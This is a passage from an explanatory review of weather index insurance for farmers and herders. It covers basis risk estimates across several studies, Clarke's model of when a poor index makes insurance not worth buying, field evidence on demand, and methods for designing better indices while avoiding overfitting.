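Keller and Saitone (2022), in *Basis risk in the pasture, rangeland, and forage insurance program*, studied nearly 63 million acres in California. They estimated complete misses at 14 to 25 percent and failure to pay for one period at 31 to 46 percent. When the insurance did pay, the payment was too small to cover the forage loss in 36 percent of cases. On the state's south-central coast, Feuz, Bosworth and colleagues found complete misses of 11 percent and a 48 percent chance that at least one period would fail to pay. The 48 percent includes complete misses, so the comparable Nebraska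 figure is 56 percent rather than 44 percent, which excludes them.

Better rain gauges would solve only a small part of the problem. Yu and colleagues, whose work Belgacem and Parsons summarise, estimated missed-loss rates of 26 to 43 percent at three research ranches on the Great Plains. Putting a gauge on each ranch would have lowered those rates by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Forage also depends on temperature and land quality, which a rainfall index leaves out.

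### Why sellers collected so little loss data

An index insurer can price its contracts and pay claims without knowing what its customers lost, so it gains little by finding out. Jensen and his co-authors point out that avoiding the cost of collecting such data is one of the main selling points of index insurance. A company that surveyed its customers every season would give up part of that saving.

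Most farmers in India's subsidised weather scheme had no choice about buying, and state governments chose one insurer for each district. This left insurers less chance to attract buyers by using loss data to design a better index. A company that paid for years of field measurements could also lose the district to a cheaper rival. Clarke and colleagues found a "striking absence of rigorous statistical analysis" to help insurers choose between indices, and suggested that competition may have reduced the private benefits of designing better ones.

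The measurements are also expensive. Virginia Tech (2026) describes a study that used more than 13,000 crop cuts, which are small samples of maize harvested and weighed in Kenyan fields. It also notes that many developing countries have few historical yield records. Much of the evidence has therefore come from organizations that were not selling insurance. Aid agencies helped pay for the Marsabit survey, and the non-profit One Acre Fund collected the 14,000 crop cuts that Stigler and Lobell used to check their satellite estimates.

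Without such data, poorly supported figures could circulate for years. One paper attributed 50 percent of the variation in Indian crop yields to rainfall without giving a source, and another attributed 90 percent. The village study traced the 90 percent figure to a 1976 report by a government commission, where it appears to have applied only to cotton and groundnuts. The 50 percent figure may have come from a regression in the same report.

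### The estimates side by side

| Study | Place and period | Measure of loss | Index | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Northern Kenya, surveys 2009–2012 | Animal deaths reported by 736 households | Satellite greenness | 69% of high-loss risk remained, before premiums |
| Clarke and colleagues | One Indian state, 1999–2007 | Average yields in subdistricts | 270 weather products | No payout in 1 in 3 total crop losses; ρ = 0.14 |
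| *Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* | 30 villages, 2009–2013 | Yields on individual parcels | None; all seasonal weather | Weather explained 19–20% of yield variance |
| Stigler and Lobell | Kenya, 2016–2019 | Satellite estimates of maize yields | Best possible ward index; simple weather and greenness indices | 52% of yield variance explained; about 11% |
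| Belgacem and Parsons | Nebraska, 1988–2023 | Forage modelled from satellite images | Rainfall in two periods | Neither period paid in 12% of losses |
| Keller and Saitone | California rangeland | Satellite greenness | Rainfall in two periods | Neither period paid in 14–25% of losses |
| Feuz and colleagues | South-central coast of California | Forage at 12 monitoring sites | Rainfall in two periods | Neither period paid in 11% of losses |

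The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these programmes. The Indian estimate of one in three is for the loss of an entire harvest, while the Nebraska figure of 12 percent includes much smaller losses. In Nebraska, a rancher with 90 percent cover counted as having a loss when forage was just over 10 percent below normal. The Nebraska study also counts any payment from either period, however small, as avoiding a complete miss.

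The studies also use different levels of averaging. The Indian and Nebraska figures compare the index with averages over many farms, while the Marsabit figures include each household's own losses. The Marsabit contract would appear to remove 63 percent of the risk instead of 31 percent if it were judged only against division averages.

Errors in the loss data can look like basis risk. The satellite estimates of Kenyan maize yields had an average correlation over time of only 0.5 with yields weighed in the same wards, so some of the apparent failures of the weather indices may be errors in the yield estimates. Herders can also misremember how many animals died and when. If the index and the loss estimate both come from satellite images, they may share errors, which would make the index seem more accurate than it is.

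## When is a poor index worse than no insurance?

Insurance that removes only part of a household's risk can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough, but when the index misses a loss, the farmer loses the premium as well as the crop. In *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, Clarke (2011) worked out when this danger should stop a sensible person from buying.

The paper, later published in a journal as Clarke (2016), addressed two puzzles. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought rainfall insurance, although the great majority named rainfall as the most important risk they faced. The most risk-averse people, who should want insurance most, also seemed to want it least. Other economists had blamed poor understanding, distrust or a lack of cash. Clarke showed that farmers who understood the contract perfectly might make the same choices.

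### Four kinds of season

Clarke reduces a farmer's year to two events, a loss and a payout, each of which either happens or doesn't. A loss of L occurs with probability p, and the index triggers a payout with probability q. As before, r is the probability of a loss without a payout. These three numbers determine the chances of all four kinds of season. The farmer covers a share α of the possible loss and pays

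premium = q × m × αL

where m is the premium multiple, so the insurer charges m times the expected payout.

Suppose a farmer has $150 and could lose $100 of it. Losses and payouts each occur in one season in three, so p = q = 1/3, and a loss occurs without a payout in one season in nine, so r = 1/9. The farmer covers half the loss at a multiple of 1.25, so the premium is 1/3 × 1.25 × $50, or about $20.83.

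| Season | Probability | In the example | Wealth without cover | Wealth with half cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no payout | r | 1/9 | $50 | $29.2 |
| Loss, payout | p − r | 2/9 | $50 | $79.2 |
| No loss, no payout | 1 − q − r | 5/9 | $150 | $129.2 |
| No loss, payout | q + r − p | 1/9 | $150 | $179.2 |

This index is better than many in use. Its correlation with losses is 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the Indian weather products described earlier. If payouts were random, r would equal p(1 − q), or 2/9, so the index fails to pay for half as many losses as random payouts would.

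When the index is right, the insurance narrows the difference in wealth between a bad season and a good one from $100 to $50. But because the index can be wrong, the lowest possible wealth falls from $50 to $29.2, and the highest rises from $150 to $179.2. Average wealth falls from $116.7 to $112.5 because the premium includes a margin for the insurer.

### Why the most cautious buyers should refuse

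An extremely risk-averse person judges a choice by its worst possible outcome. Index insurance makes that outcome worse at any premium above zero, so such a person should buy none. By contrast, full indemnity cover at the same multiple would cost $41.7 and raise the farmer's lowest possible wealth from $50 to $108.3, so the same person should insure the whole loss. Clarke notes that even a refund of the premium after a loss the index missed would lead this person to buy index cover.

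Someone who cares only about average wealth should also refuse, since the premium exceeds the expected payout. Demand therefore comes from people between these extremes. Clarke proved that, at such prices, the best amount of cover rises and then falls as risk aversion increases, unless the price is so high that nobody should buy. The proof covers the two standard families of utility function.

One of these families has a risk-aversion coefficient that equals 1 for the logarithm used earlier. In the example, buyers with a coefficient below about 0.6 should take no cover. The best amount of cover peaks at just under a fifth of the loss, near a coefficient of 2, then falls to about 10 percent at a coefficient of 5 and 5 percent at a coefficient of 10. Covering half the loss, as in the table, is too much for any of these buyers.

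### The price at which nobody should buy

As noted earlier, Clarke showed that cautious farmers should buy nothing if their payouts in bad seasons average less than the premium. With only one size of loss, no risk-averse person should buy any cover when:

r ≥ p(1 − qm)

This rearranges to (p − r)/p ≤ qm. The left side is the chance that a loss brings a payout, and the right side is the premium for a dollar of cover. In the example, a dollar of cover pays 67 cents on average in seasons with a loss, and at m = 2 it also costs 67 cents. At that price the farmer breaks even on average in bad seasons and loses money in good ones. At higher prices the farmer loses money on average in both. Paying more than the expected payout makes sense only if the contract moves some money into the bad seasons.

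Demand should shrink well before the price reaches this limit. Economists commonly assume that people mind a given gamble less as they grow richer, and Clarke derived a tighter bound for such people. In the example, they should never cover more than 75 percent of the loss when m = 1, about 32 percent when m = 1.25, or 5.4 percent when m = 1.8.

The limit is higher for rare disasters, because insurance that rarely pays out has a low premium to begin with. Solving the condition for m gives a limit of (1 − r/p)/q. If payouts come once every ten years instead of once every three, and the index still misses a third of all losses, the limit rises from 2 to about 6.7.

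A government that measures poverty by counting people below a poverty line might favour a contract that the poor would refuse. Suppose the line is $70. The farmer in the example falls below it in one season out of three without insurance, but in only one out of nine with half cover, because $79.2 is above the line. Half cover reduces the expected number of poor people by two thirds. The count doesn't reflect that a farmer whose loss the index misses now has $29.2 instead of $50. Clarke points out that subsidised index insurance could therefore meet a poverty target even if every farmer would rather have the subsidy in cash.

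### What the model implies for maize

Clarke applied the model to weather insurance for maize in 31 subdistricts of a developing country, left unnamed for confidentiality. For each year from 1999 to 2007, the data paired each subdistrict's average yield with the payout its 2009 product would have made that year, giving 261 usable pairs. Clarke expressed each payout as a share of the largest that the product would have made in those years, then sorted the pairs by yield into 20 groups.

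The worst group contained 13 harvests, and in five of them the insurance would have paid nothing. The average payout in that group was 52.0 percent of the maximum, which is 1.75 times the average of 29.7 percent over all harvests. If the premium is more than 1.75 times the expected payout, it exceeds the average payout even after the worst harvests, and no risk-averse farmer should buy the insurance.

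The best amount of cover was small even at lower prices. With the example's family of utility functions, it was at most 9.6 percent of the largest possible loss at a fair price, 2.7 percent at m = 1.25 and 0.9 percent at m = 1.5. Other researchers had calculated multiples of 1.75 to 5.26 for seven unsubsidised rainfall policies in India. If the Indian indices tracked yields no better than the maize products did, farmers were right to buy no cover.

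The figure of 1.75 is imprecise because it rests on only 13 harvests. If one of the five failures had brought a full payout, the limit would have been about 2.0. But these yields are again subdistrict averages, so an individual farmer would probably face a lower limit.

### Do farmers buy less when the index is worse?

Farmers who live far from a weather station may differ from others in wealth, education or access to markets, so a simple comparison by distance can mislead. Hill, Robles and Ceballos avoided this problem in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India* (2013) by installing three new stations at random locations in Madhya Pradesh. Villages that used the new stations were on average about 5 km from their station, compared with about 10 km for villages that used existing ones. A private insurer offered rainfall cover in 72 villages in 2011 and 2012, and the researchers gave out random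 discounts.

Only 6.8 percent of the sampled households bought cover in the first year and 4.0 percent in the second. In 2011, a 10 percent price cut raised take-up by about 1.3 percentage points, while doubling the distance to the gauge lowered take-up by about 1.25 points, nearly a fifth of its average. Households within 5 km of the gauge were about four times as sensitive to the price as those more than 12 km away. This fits Clarke's model, in which a modest discount cannot make a very poor index worth buying.

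The effect of distance was less robust than the effect of price. Distance did not significantly change how much insurance households bought, and in 2012 the estimate based on the random placement of stations was close to zero. Ceballos (2017) later analyzed the same trial in *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers' Weather Index Insurance Products* and likewise found that the effect of new stations diminished in the second year while the effect of discounts persisted. Mobarak and Rosenzweig (2012), cited by Hill and colleagues, also found that demand falls with distance from the station.

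The trial gives only weak support to the idea that demand rises and then falls with risk aversion. The researchers measured risk aversion with a question about hypothetical lotteries. Moderately risk-averse households were somewhat more likely to buy insurance than those with low or high risk aversion, but the differences were not statistically significant. So few households bought insurance that the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect.

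Two other studies estimated basis risk directly instead of using distance. In *How basis risk and spatiotemporal adverse selection influence demand for index insurance*, Jensen, Mude and Barrett (2018) estimated it for individual herders in northern Kenya by comparing their past losses with the payouts. In *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021) reported that herders who had experienced larger errors bought less. About 16 percent of households bought the insurance, and the buyers covered 24 percent on average. The errors measured by this method may be related to households' earlier decisions to buy.

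Kodama and colleagues had kept rain gauges on the plots of 48 households in southern Zambia for five seasons. They combined these readings with older weather records to estimate each household's r. They then sold the households insurance at a fair price for three years, changing the contract each year to vary each household's r. This let them compare each household with itself, so that lasting differences between households would not affect the results.

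A household's plot had a 13 percent chance of drought on average. The chance of a drought with no payout, r, ranged from 6.0 to 9.4 percent depending on the year, so the contracts missed between about half and nearly three quarters of droughts. Cutting r by 5 percentage points would have raised purchases by 32 to 38 percent. But households were covering only 4 to 9 percent of their expected loss in a drought, so the increase would have added just 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points of cover. The researchers concluded that the gains would not justify the cost of reducing basis risk.

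They also found that most households bought less insurance than was optimal under the model. This comparison excludes households whose index did no better than chance, and there may have been many of them in the third year. The average r that year was 9.4 percent, while random payouts would have given 8.7 percent. On these averages, households should have bought no insurance, but they bought 2.4 units each. The contract may have been a little better than these figures suggest, because it also covered floods, which the estimate of r leaves out. Still, some of these farmers were probably buying too much insurance and others too little.

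Households in the two most risk-averse classes bought about 1.3 fewer units than moderately risk-averse ones, as Clarke's model would predict. The difference was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers compared each household with itself.

Evidence on risk aversion from Pakistan points the other way. In *Demand for Crop Insurance*, Baylis, Naeem and Zappalà (2025) asked farmers in 101 villages in Punjab how much they would pay for three hypothetical contracts. Each contract would pay 30,000 rupees per acre after a disastrous harvest, but one was based on the average harvest in the district, another on the average in the subdistrict, and the third on the farmer's own harvest. Farmers would pay about 28 rupees less for the district contract than for the subdistrict one, or roughly 10 percent of the average offer. That estimate depends on statistical adjustments, because the unadjusted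 offers for the three contracts were similar.

More risk-averse farmers in Punjab offered more for insurance, and there was no sign that demand declined at high levels of risk aversion. This is only weak evidence against Clarke's model, because the farmers were not spending real money on the insurance and could choose only full cover or none. The result also pools all three contracts, including one whose payout depended on the farmer's own harvest. More risk-averse farmers should want that contract more, because it is close to ordinary insurance.

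### Price, trust, cash and understanding

Basis risk is one of several explanations for low demand, and in the field trials price mattered at least as much. In the first year in Madhya Pradesh, raising take-up by 10 percentage points would have cost roughly $5 per person through discounts, $13 per household through new weather stations and $20 per person through extra training. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of stations, which last for years. In Punjab, 51 percent of farmers would pay something for insurance, 39 percent wanted it only if it was free, and 10 percent would not take it even then.

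Price and basis risk are hard to separate, because the highest price worth paying depends on how often the index fails. But price alone cannot explain why the Zambian households covered less than a tenth of their expected loss, since they paid no more than the expected payout.

Distrust of the insurer has the same effect in Clarke's model as a bad index. A farmer who suspects that the insurer will go bankrupt or find an excuse not to pay assigns a higher value to r, and may be right to do so. In villages of Madhya Pradesh where the insurer made no offer, 93 percent of households trusted government insurance to pay and only 19 percent trusted private insurance. Buyers who received a payout in 2011 were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy again in 2012, although only 14 households had received one.

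A shortage of cash is a more independent explanation for low take-up. Premiums usually fall due before planting, when farmers have the least money and the most expenses. VoxDev's *Increasing crop insurance adoption among smallholder farmers* (2024) describes an experiment with 605 farmers in which some could pay the premium at harvest instead. Demand was high among farmers who could pay later, and the poorest and those shortest of cash responded most. Another group was offered a lower price but had to pay upfront, and only 6 percent bought the insurance, hardly different from take-up at the full price. Clarke's model cannot capture this effect because it treats the whole year as a single moment.

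A shortage of cash does not seem to have kept the Zambian households from buying insurance. One unit cost about half a day's casual wage, and many of the farmers had just won small amounts of cash in a lottery game run by the researchers. Those who won more did not buy significantly more insurance.

Better understanding of index insurance might raise demand, or lower it by helping people see how the contract could fail. In Madhya Pradesh, two extra hours of training raised take-up by about 5 percentage points in the first season, but the effect was gone by the second. Some months after the training, those households knew no more about the insurance than others did. In Punjab, farmers who said they knew what insurance was would generally pay more for it, but the size of the area behind the index also had more effect on how much they would pay.

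Index insurance is hard to evaluate because two things are uncertain, whether the farmer will have a loss and whether the index will match it. Some people dislike a compound risk like this more than a simple one with the same overall odds. *Compound-risk Aversion, Ambiguity and the Willingness to Pay for Microinsurance* reports that 57 percent of the cotton farmers who played games in southern Mali showed this aversion to some degree. In a simulation based on the same kind of data, *Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* found that this aversion lowers demand for a conventional index contract. Farmers who have it would refuse some contracts that Clarke's model recommends.

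### Do buyers gain?

Most field trials measure how many people buy insurance, not whether they should have bought it. In *Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether people buy it when they should. In a laboratory, they made each of 202 students 54 offers of index insurance with real money at stake, varying the premium, the loss and the chance that the index would match the loss. Each student also chose between two lotteries 100 times. The researchers used these choices to estimate the student's attitude to risk and then calculate which offers the student should have accepted.

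The students bought insurance in 59 percent of their decisions, but their estimated preferences implied that they should have bought it in 50 percent. Much of the harm came from the 22 percent of students who consistently misjudged compound risks. When the researchers explained the two risks separately, these students bought insurance in 70 percent of their decisions and the others in 57 percent. When the screen also displayed the combined chance of each final outcome, both groups bought it in 59 percent.

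Among the students who misjudged compound risks, the share of correct decisions rose from 44 to 49 percent when the combined chances were shown, still slightly below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. These students may have chosen that badly, or the lotteries may have given a poor estimate of what they wanted from insurance.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the opposite error. In Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2017), *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, students started with $20 and could lose $15. Many turned down insurance that would have benefited them because the risk was compound, and those who saw the combined probabilities bought more and gained more. Difficulty with compound risk can lead people to buy too much or too little insurance, and it is not clear why the two experiments differ. In both, the number of people who bought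 insurance was a poor guide to how much they benefited.

The students in the laboratory had far less at stake than a farmer who could lose a year's food, and they knew the chance that the index would match their loss, which farmers have to guess. Farmers' guesses can be too pessimistic. Ceballos used a rainfall model for an area of Uruguay to estimate that insurance against excess rain would fail to pay in one to five of every ten cases of critical crop loss, depending on the farm's location. Farmers overestimated how quickly the index worsened with distance from the gauge. Even far from the gauge, r was generally low enough for a risk-averse farmer to want some cover. The estimate includes only errors due to distance, so the true r would be higher.

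### Where imperfect cover has helped

Trials in which farmers received insurance free or at a discount had more favourable results. Karlan and co-authors (2014) found that farmers in Ghana invested more in their crops when they had rainfall insurance, even though it could not cover every loss. Janzen and Carter (2018) found that insurance helped herders in northern Kenya keep their animals after a drought. J-PAL's *Leveraging index insurance to protect farmers from weather-based risk*, a review by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, concludes that well-designed insurance protects small farmers but that demand is low at market prices.

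Index insurance has a small average effect on investment. Castaing and Gazeaud combined eight experiments in *Do Index Insurance Programs Live Up to Their Promises?* and found that wider access to index insurance raised productive investment by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations. Low take-up probably lowers this average, since farmers who decline insurance have little reason to invest differently. In a summary for the World Bank, Castaing and Gazeaud wrote that the results varied widely between experiments and tempered the early enthusiasm for index insurance.

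These benefits are compatible with Clarke's model. If the index does better than chance, any ordinary risk-averse person should buy at least a little cover at a fair or subsidised price. Free cover can't make the worst outcome worse. In the example, a farmer given half cover for free would still have $50 after a loss the index missed, and $100 instead of $50 after a loss it caught. The harm in the model comes from the premium, so a contract that is bad value at market prices may be worth having when someone else pays.

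Higher investment does not prove that insured farmers are safer. Farmers who spend more on seed and fertiliser because they are insured have more to lose in a season when the index misses their losses. Harrison and colleagues (2017) criticise evaluations that measure such activity but not whether the insurance improved people's protection against risk.

Insurance can also help a farmer get a loan, and the profit from investing it may exceed the premium. Clarke treats this profit as a reduction in the effective price of the insurance. If the reduction brings the multiple below 1, people who care little about risk should take as much of the loan and insurance package as they can. More cautious people should take less, because a failed harvest without a payout would leave them with a debt as well. The most cautious should accept the package only if the extra profit covers the whole premium.

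## How much have better indices narrowed the gap?

The designer of an index chooses what to measure, matches it to the crop's calendar, fits a payout rule to past losses, and tests the contract on records left out of the fitting. Each step can lower the design risk, but not the idiosyncratic risk. Tests on real harvests in Niger and Cameroon found modest gains, and some of those gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers evaluated them with different data.

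### Choosing what to measure

The most obvious improvement is to move the gauge closer to the farm. If every storm has a radius of 20 km and can strike anywhere, the geometry of the storm model that Gao and colleagues used implies that a gauge 20 km from a farm misses 61 percent of the storms that damage the farm. A gauge 10 km away misses 31 percent, and one 5 km away misses 16 percent. Halving the distance roughly halves the misses, but doing this across a whole region takes about four times as many gauges.

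Real farms gain less, because storms passing between gauges cause only some of the errors. Leblois, Quirion and colleagues (2011), in *Weather Index Drought Insurance*, studied millet growers around Niamey, Niger. Surveyors had recorded the yields of at least 30 growers in each of ten villages from 2004 to 2009. Every plot was within 3 km of a weather station, so distance hardly mattered, yet yields varied nearly as much within villages as between them. Half of the growers had suffered damage unrelated to water, mostly from insects, and no gauge could have detected this damage because it did not follow the rainfall.

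Satellites can replace gauges where gauges are scarce. Gao and colleagues cite a German study by Möllmann and co-authors, who found that a satellite index of vegetation health significantly reduced basis risk, particularly in areas with few stations. Results from Africa are less consistent. In Stigler and Lobell's Kenyan data, simple greenness indices did no better than rainfall.

Leblois, Quirion and Sultan (2012), in *Weather Index-Based Insurance in a Cash Crop Regulated Sector*, tested satellite measures of greenness as an insurance index for cotton in northern Cameroon. A state-owned company buys all the cotton there and keeps records for 38 sectors, which average about 900 square kilometres each. Greenness did better than total rainfall in the two driest of three large areas. But when they divided the region into five zones by rainfall, greenness helped in only one to three of them,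 depending on how they modelled growers' dislike of risk. The satellite images are free and cover almost 30 years.

### Following the crop's calendar

Ideally, a rainfall index would start on the sowing date. An insurer cannot cheaply find out when each farmer sowed, but it can estimate the date from the first heavy rains of the season. In Niger, indices that used the estimated date did at least as well as those that used the recorded date.

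In Cameroon, recorded sowing dates worked much better than dates estimated from rainfall. Cotton growers there often sow well after the rains begin, partly because the cotton company delivers seed and fertiliser late, which rainfall data cannot show. A contract that paid growers when sowing was late was one of the most effective in the study. It would cost little to run because the company already records sowing dates, but growers have some control over when they sow.

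A more detailed index can give extra weight to rain in the stages when the crop needs it most. For Niger, this improved the fit to past harvests, but part of the improvement disappeared under a stricter test. For Cameroon, researchers divided the season into five stages by accumulated warmth and found no benefit. But they had to estimate the sowing date, so many of the stages probably began on the wrong day. A crop calendar can also go out of date. In Malawi, a drought model assumed a type of maize that many farmers no longer planted.

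### Fitting the payout to past losses

Both studies used a payout rule like the one in the opening rainfall example, with three numbers to set: the strike, the maximum payout, and the index value at which the payout reaches that maximum. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that gave growers the highest expected utility. They expressed the benefit in Niger as the percentage increase in the guaranteed income that would leave a grower as well off as their uncertain income does.

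The gain from an index depends partly on the yield data used to design the contract. Insurers often have only averages, so Leblois and colleagues fitted contracts to each village's average yield and then tested them on individual plots. The gain was about 15 percent smaller on average than with contracts fitted to the plots. In the worst case, a contract that seemed to raise the guaranteed income of very cautious growers by 4.5 percent lowered it by 2.4 percent. Village averages leave out the differences between neighbours, so contracts fitted to them set the largest payout too high, and growers paid for more cover than such an unreliable index could justify.

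The size of the area matters too. In Cameroon, the researchers compared each index with an ideal one equal to the actual profit per hectare in each sector. They measured how much each index reduced the risk premium, the amount of average income a cautious grower would give up for a steady income. With one contract for the whole region, no weather index achieved a quarter of the ideal reduction, and under two of the three models of risk aversion, simple indices such as annual rainfall did not reduce the premium at all.

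The single contract also moved money from the wet south to the dry north, because a strike set for the whole region triggers payouts more often in dry areas. Southern growers could lose even when the total gain looked respectable. Separate contracts for zones of about 10,000 square kilometres worked best, and adjusting them to each sector did not improve them further. *Price vs. weather shock hedging for cash crops*, a later paper on the same growers, again found a large basis risk "whatever the index considered".

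A designer can also fit the contract mainly to the bad seasons. Ordinary regression estimates the average loss at each reading of the index, so a payout set at that average is often smaller than the loss. Quantile regression instead estimates the level that losses stay below in a chosen share of seasons. If the share is 80 percent, the loss exceeds the payout in only one season out of five at any given reading. This protection raises the premium and leads to more overpayment. A quantile also doesn't depend on the size of the remaining shortfalls, so a loss $1 above the payout counts the same as a loss $100 above it.

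### Penalising shortfalls more than overpayments

An expectile does take account of size. For a weight γ between 0 and 1, the γ-expectile of a loss L is the payout y that minimises:

γ × average of max(L − y, 0)² + (1 − γ) × average of max(y − L, 0)²

The first term penalises shortfalls and the second penalises overpayments. When γ is one half, the two count equally and the expectile is the average loss. A higher γ gives a higher payout, because the payout is set where the average shortfall multiplied by γ equals the average overpayment multiplied by 1 − γ.

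Suppose that whenever the index triggers, the farmer has lost either $50 or $100, with equal probability. The best payout y satisfies γ(100 − y) = (1 − γ)(y − 50), where γ is the weight on underpayment and 1 − γ is the weight on overpayment, so y = 50(1 + γ). Equal weights give a payout of $75, a γ of 0.8 gives $90, and a γ of 0.9 gives $95. A payout set at a quantile of the losses would jump from $50 to $100 as the chosen quantile passed one half.

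Maier and Scherer proved that expectiles minimise basis risk when the designer weights the two errors differently and then squares them. If each dollar of shortfall counts w and each dollar of overpayment counts 1 − w, the right expectile is:

γ = w² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²)

If a dollar of shortfall is twice as bad as a dollar of overpayment, w is two thirds and γ is 0.8. When the payout varies with the index, the designer calculates a separate expectile for each index reading. The designer can do this by fitting a regression to past data that weights losses above the fitted line more heavily than losses below it.

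The best payout for a given index value can differ between farms. Maier and Scherer simulated 50 farms whose insurance payouts depended on their combined harvest. As that harvest fell, the best payout rose much faster for a farm in the middle of the area, whose yields moved closely with the total, than for one at the edge.

This method can't help a farmer whose loss never triggers the index. With equal weights, the smallest possible average squared error is, apart from a constant factor:

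P(payout) × variance of losses when the index pays + P(no payout) × average squared loss when it does not

Changing the size of the payout does not affect the second term. Weighting shortfalls more heavily raises payouts in seasons when the index triggers, but a farmer whose loss the index misses still gets nothing and pays a higher premium. Covering that farmer's loss requires a better trigger or a second one.

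The designer also has to choose the weight. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*, derive it from the buyer's expected utility, so it reflects the price of the cover and the buyer's aversion to risk. They tested this on simulated hurricane insurance for a Florida building, with a premium multiple m of 1.2. The best weight w was about 0.19, 0.59 or 0.72, depending on how losses varied between storms with the same wind speed.

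The best weight was lowest when losses at a given wind speed could fall far below their average but rise only slightly above it, and highest when they could rise further above the average than fall below it. In their earlier paper, they had expected realistic weights to be at least 0.5, since buyers mind a shortfall more than a windfall. The value of 0.19 means that a designer cannot rely on that intuition and needs to know the spread of losses at each reading, which takes far more loss data to estimate than an average does.

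In the simulation, more risk-averse buyers wanted a higher weight, whereas the most risk-averse buyers in Clarke's model want no index insurance. Those buyers worry about a severe loss with no payout. In the simulation, a severe loss always brought some payment, because at the wind speed that triggers a payout, the average loss was about 3 percent of the building's value and the largest possible loss was less than 6 percent.

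In another of their examples, the index misses larger losses. A buyer with $100 loses $50 or $100 when the index triggers, which happens half the time, and loses nothing or $40 when it doesn't. At a multiple of 1.2, this buyer should refuse every expectile contract, because even the smallest, which pays $50, costs too much. But on the same figures, a payout of about $16 would leave the buyer slightly better off than no insurance. An expectile contract cannot pay less than the smallest loss possible when the index triggers, so the method rules out the small amounts of cover that Clarke's model recommends when an index is poor.

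Neither paper tested expectile contracts on real losses. The evidence so far is that the method works as intended when the designer knows how losses are distributed.

### Letting a computer find the index

Machine learning can search through many more combinations of measurements than a person can. Gao and colleagues cite research by Cesarini and co-authors, who found that neural networks could classify extreme weather events in the Dominican Republic more accurately.

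Niakh (2026), in *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices*, fits one shared index to many different producers who do not want to reveal their losses. The producers are up to 121 large solar farms in Germany. They sell electricity a day ahead based on a weather forecast, and lose money when the sun is weaker than forecast. The index combines the forecast errors for total and direct sunlight, both measured at Munich.

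In federated learning, each farm adjusts the weights of a shared index to fit its own records and sends only the adjusted weights to a central computer, which combines them and returns the result for another round. Niakh showed that simple averaging favours farms with stable, predictable losses, which need the insurance least. Their records favour a particular set of weights more strongly, so they change the average more. In a group of 50 farms, a method that corrects for this lowered the measure of misfit only from about 2.24 to 2.21.

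The misfit fell from 2.23 to 1.74 as the group grew from 50 farms to 121. The two figures cover different sets of farms, so the drop may be partly because the added farms were easier to fit. Niakh also reconstructed the losses instead of using real records, by feeding weather data into a model of solar production and then applying electricity prices and tariffs. Broken equipment and dirty panels therefore caused no losses in the data, so the index probably looks more accurate than it would be in use.

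Solar power suits this kind of method better than farming does because it provides more data. The dataset has a value for every day from 2012 to 2022, about 4,000 in all, while a field with one harvest a year would have provided 11.

### When a good fit is an accident

With so few harvests, an index can match past losses by chance. This is overfitting, and it becomes more likely as the designer adds adjustable parts to an index or tries more indices. Suppose someone tests 20 independent indices that have nothing to do with yields and keeps the one that fits best. That index will typically seem to explain about 45 percent of the variance in yields over ten seasons, or about 23 percent over 20 seasons, even though it will explain none of the variance in later seasons.

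Adding more farms doesn't solve the problem if they all experienced the same seasons. Records from 300 neighbouring farms over six years show a lot about how the farms differ, but they cover only six seasons of monsoon or drought.

The usual safeguard is to fit the contract to part of the data and test it on the rest. In Niger, Leblois and colleagues fitted each contract to nine villages and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each village in turn. They adjusted the results to keep the insurer's margin at 10 percent of payouts. The table shows the gain in guaranteed income for growers with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3.

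| Rainfall index | Gain when fitted and tested on all ten villages | Gain in villages left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Total from recorded sowing date | 2.61% | 0.21% |
| Same, counting at most 30 mm a day | 3.48% | 2.69% |
| Total over estimated season | 3.00% | 1.65% |
| Same, counting at most 30 mm a day | 3.76% | 3.05% |
| Weighted by growth stage | 3.95% | 2.67% |
| Weighted by growth stage, at most 30 mm a day | 3.95% | 2.46% |

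Across all six indices and risk-aversion coefficients from 1 to 4, the gain fell by 9 to 92 percent, and by 38 percent on average. A simpler index overtook the two most elaborate ones, which had looked best. The simpler index counts at most 30 mm of rain a day because a crop cannot use more. This adjustment has a physical basis and requires no additional estimates from the harvests, which may be why its advantage lasted.

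The ranking is still uncertain. For growers with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the index weighted by growth stage still did slightly better, with a gain of 1.39 percent against 1.33 percent for the simpler index. Leblois and colleagues welcomed the simple index's good performance partly because growers would find it easier to understand. They also concluded that insurance was worth its running costs only for fairly risk-averse growers, typically those with a coefficient of at least 2. These figures come from a 2011 conference paper that the researchers developed into a 2014 journal article.

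A badly fitted contract can also shift money between growers and the insurer. Before the adjustment for the insurer's margin, the contract based on total rainfall from the recorded sowing date left growers with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 about 1.5 percent worse off than with no insurance. The insurer's surplus was 45 percent of payouts instead of the planned 10 percent. For the least cautious growers, the insurer lost money on most of the contracts.

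Even this test was fairly lenient. The village left out had lived through the same six seasons as the other nine, so the test shows whether a contract works in a new place but not in a new year. The researchers had also tried several other indices, including counts of heavy rains and dry spells, and dropped them because they performed poorly. If a designer chooses the index using all the data, leaving out a village afterwards doesn't remove the advantage of having already seen that village's data. A stricter test would leave out whole seasons and repeat the choice of index each time.

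The Cameroon study shows how an index can fit past data by coincidence. Contracts based on high temperatures seemed to work very well over the full period, but the large gains disappeared when the researchers removed the years after 2004. The country's cotton sector had collapsed in those years while temperatures were rising, and the researchers suspected that the two were unrelated.

Another result from Cameroon may also be due to chance. In the south, the average temperature in March predicted bad cotton harvests surprisingly well, although growers do not start sowing until late May. The connection could be real, but the researchers tested many indices on only 14 seasons, reported the best ones, and held back no seasons to check them.

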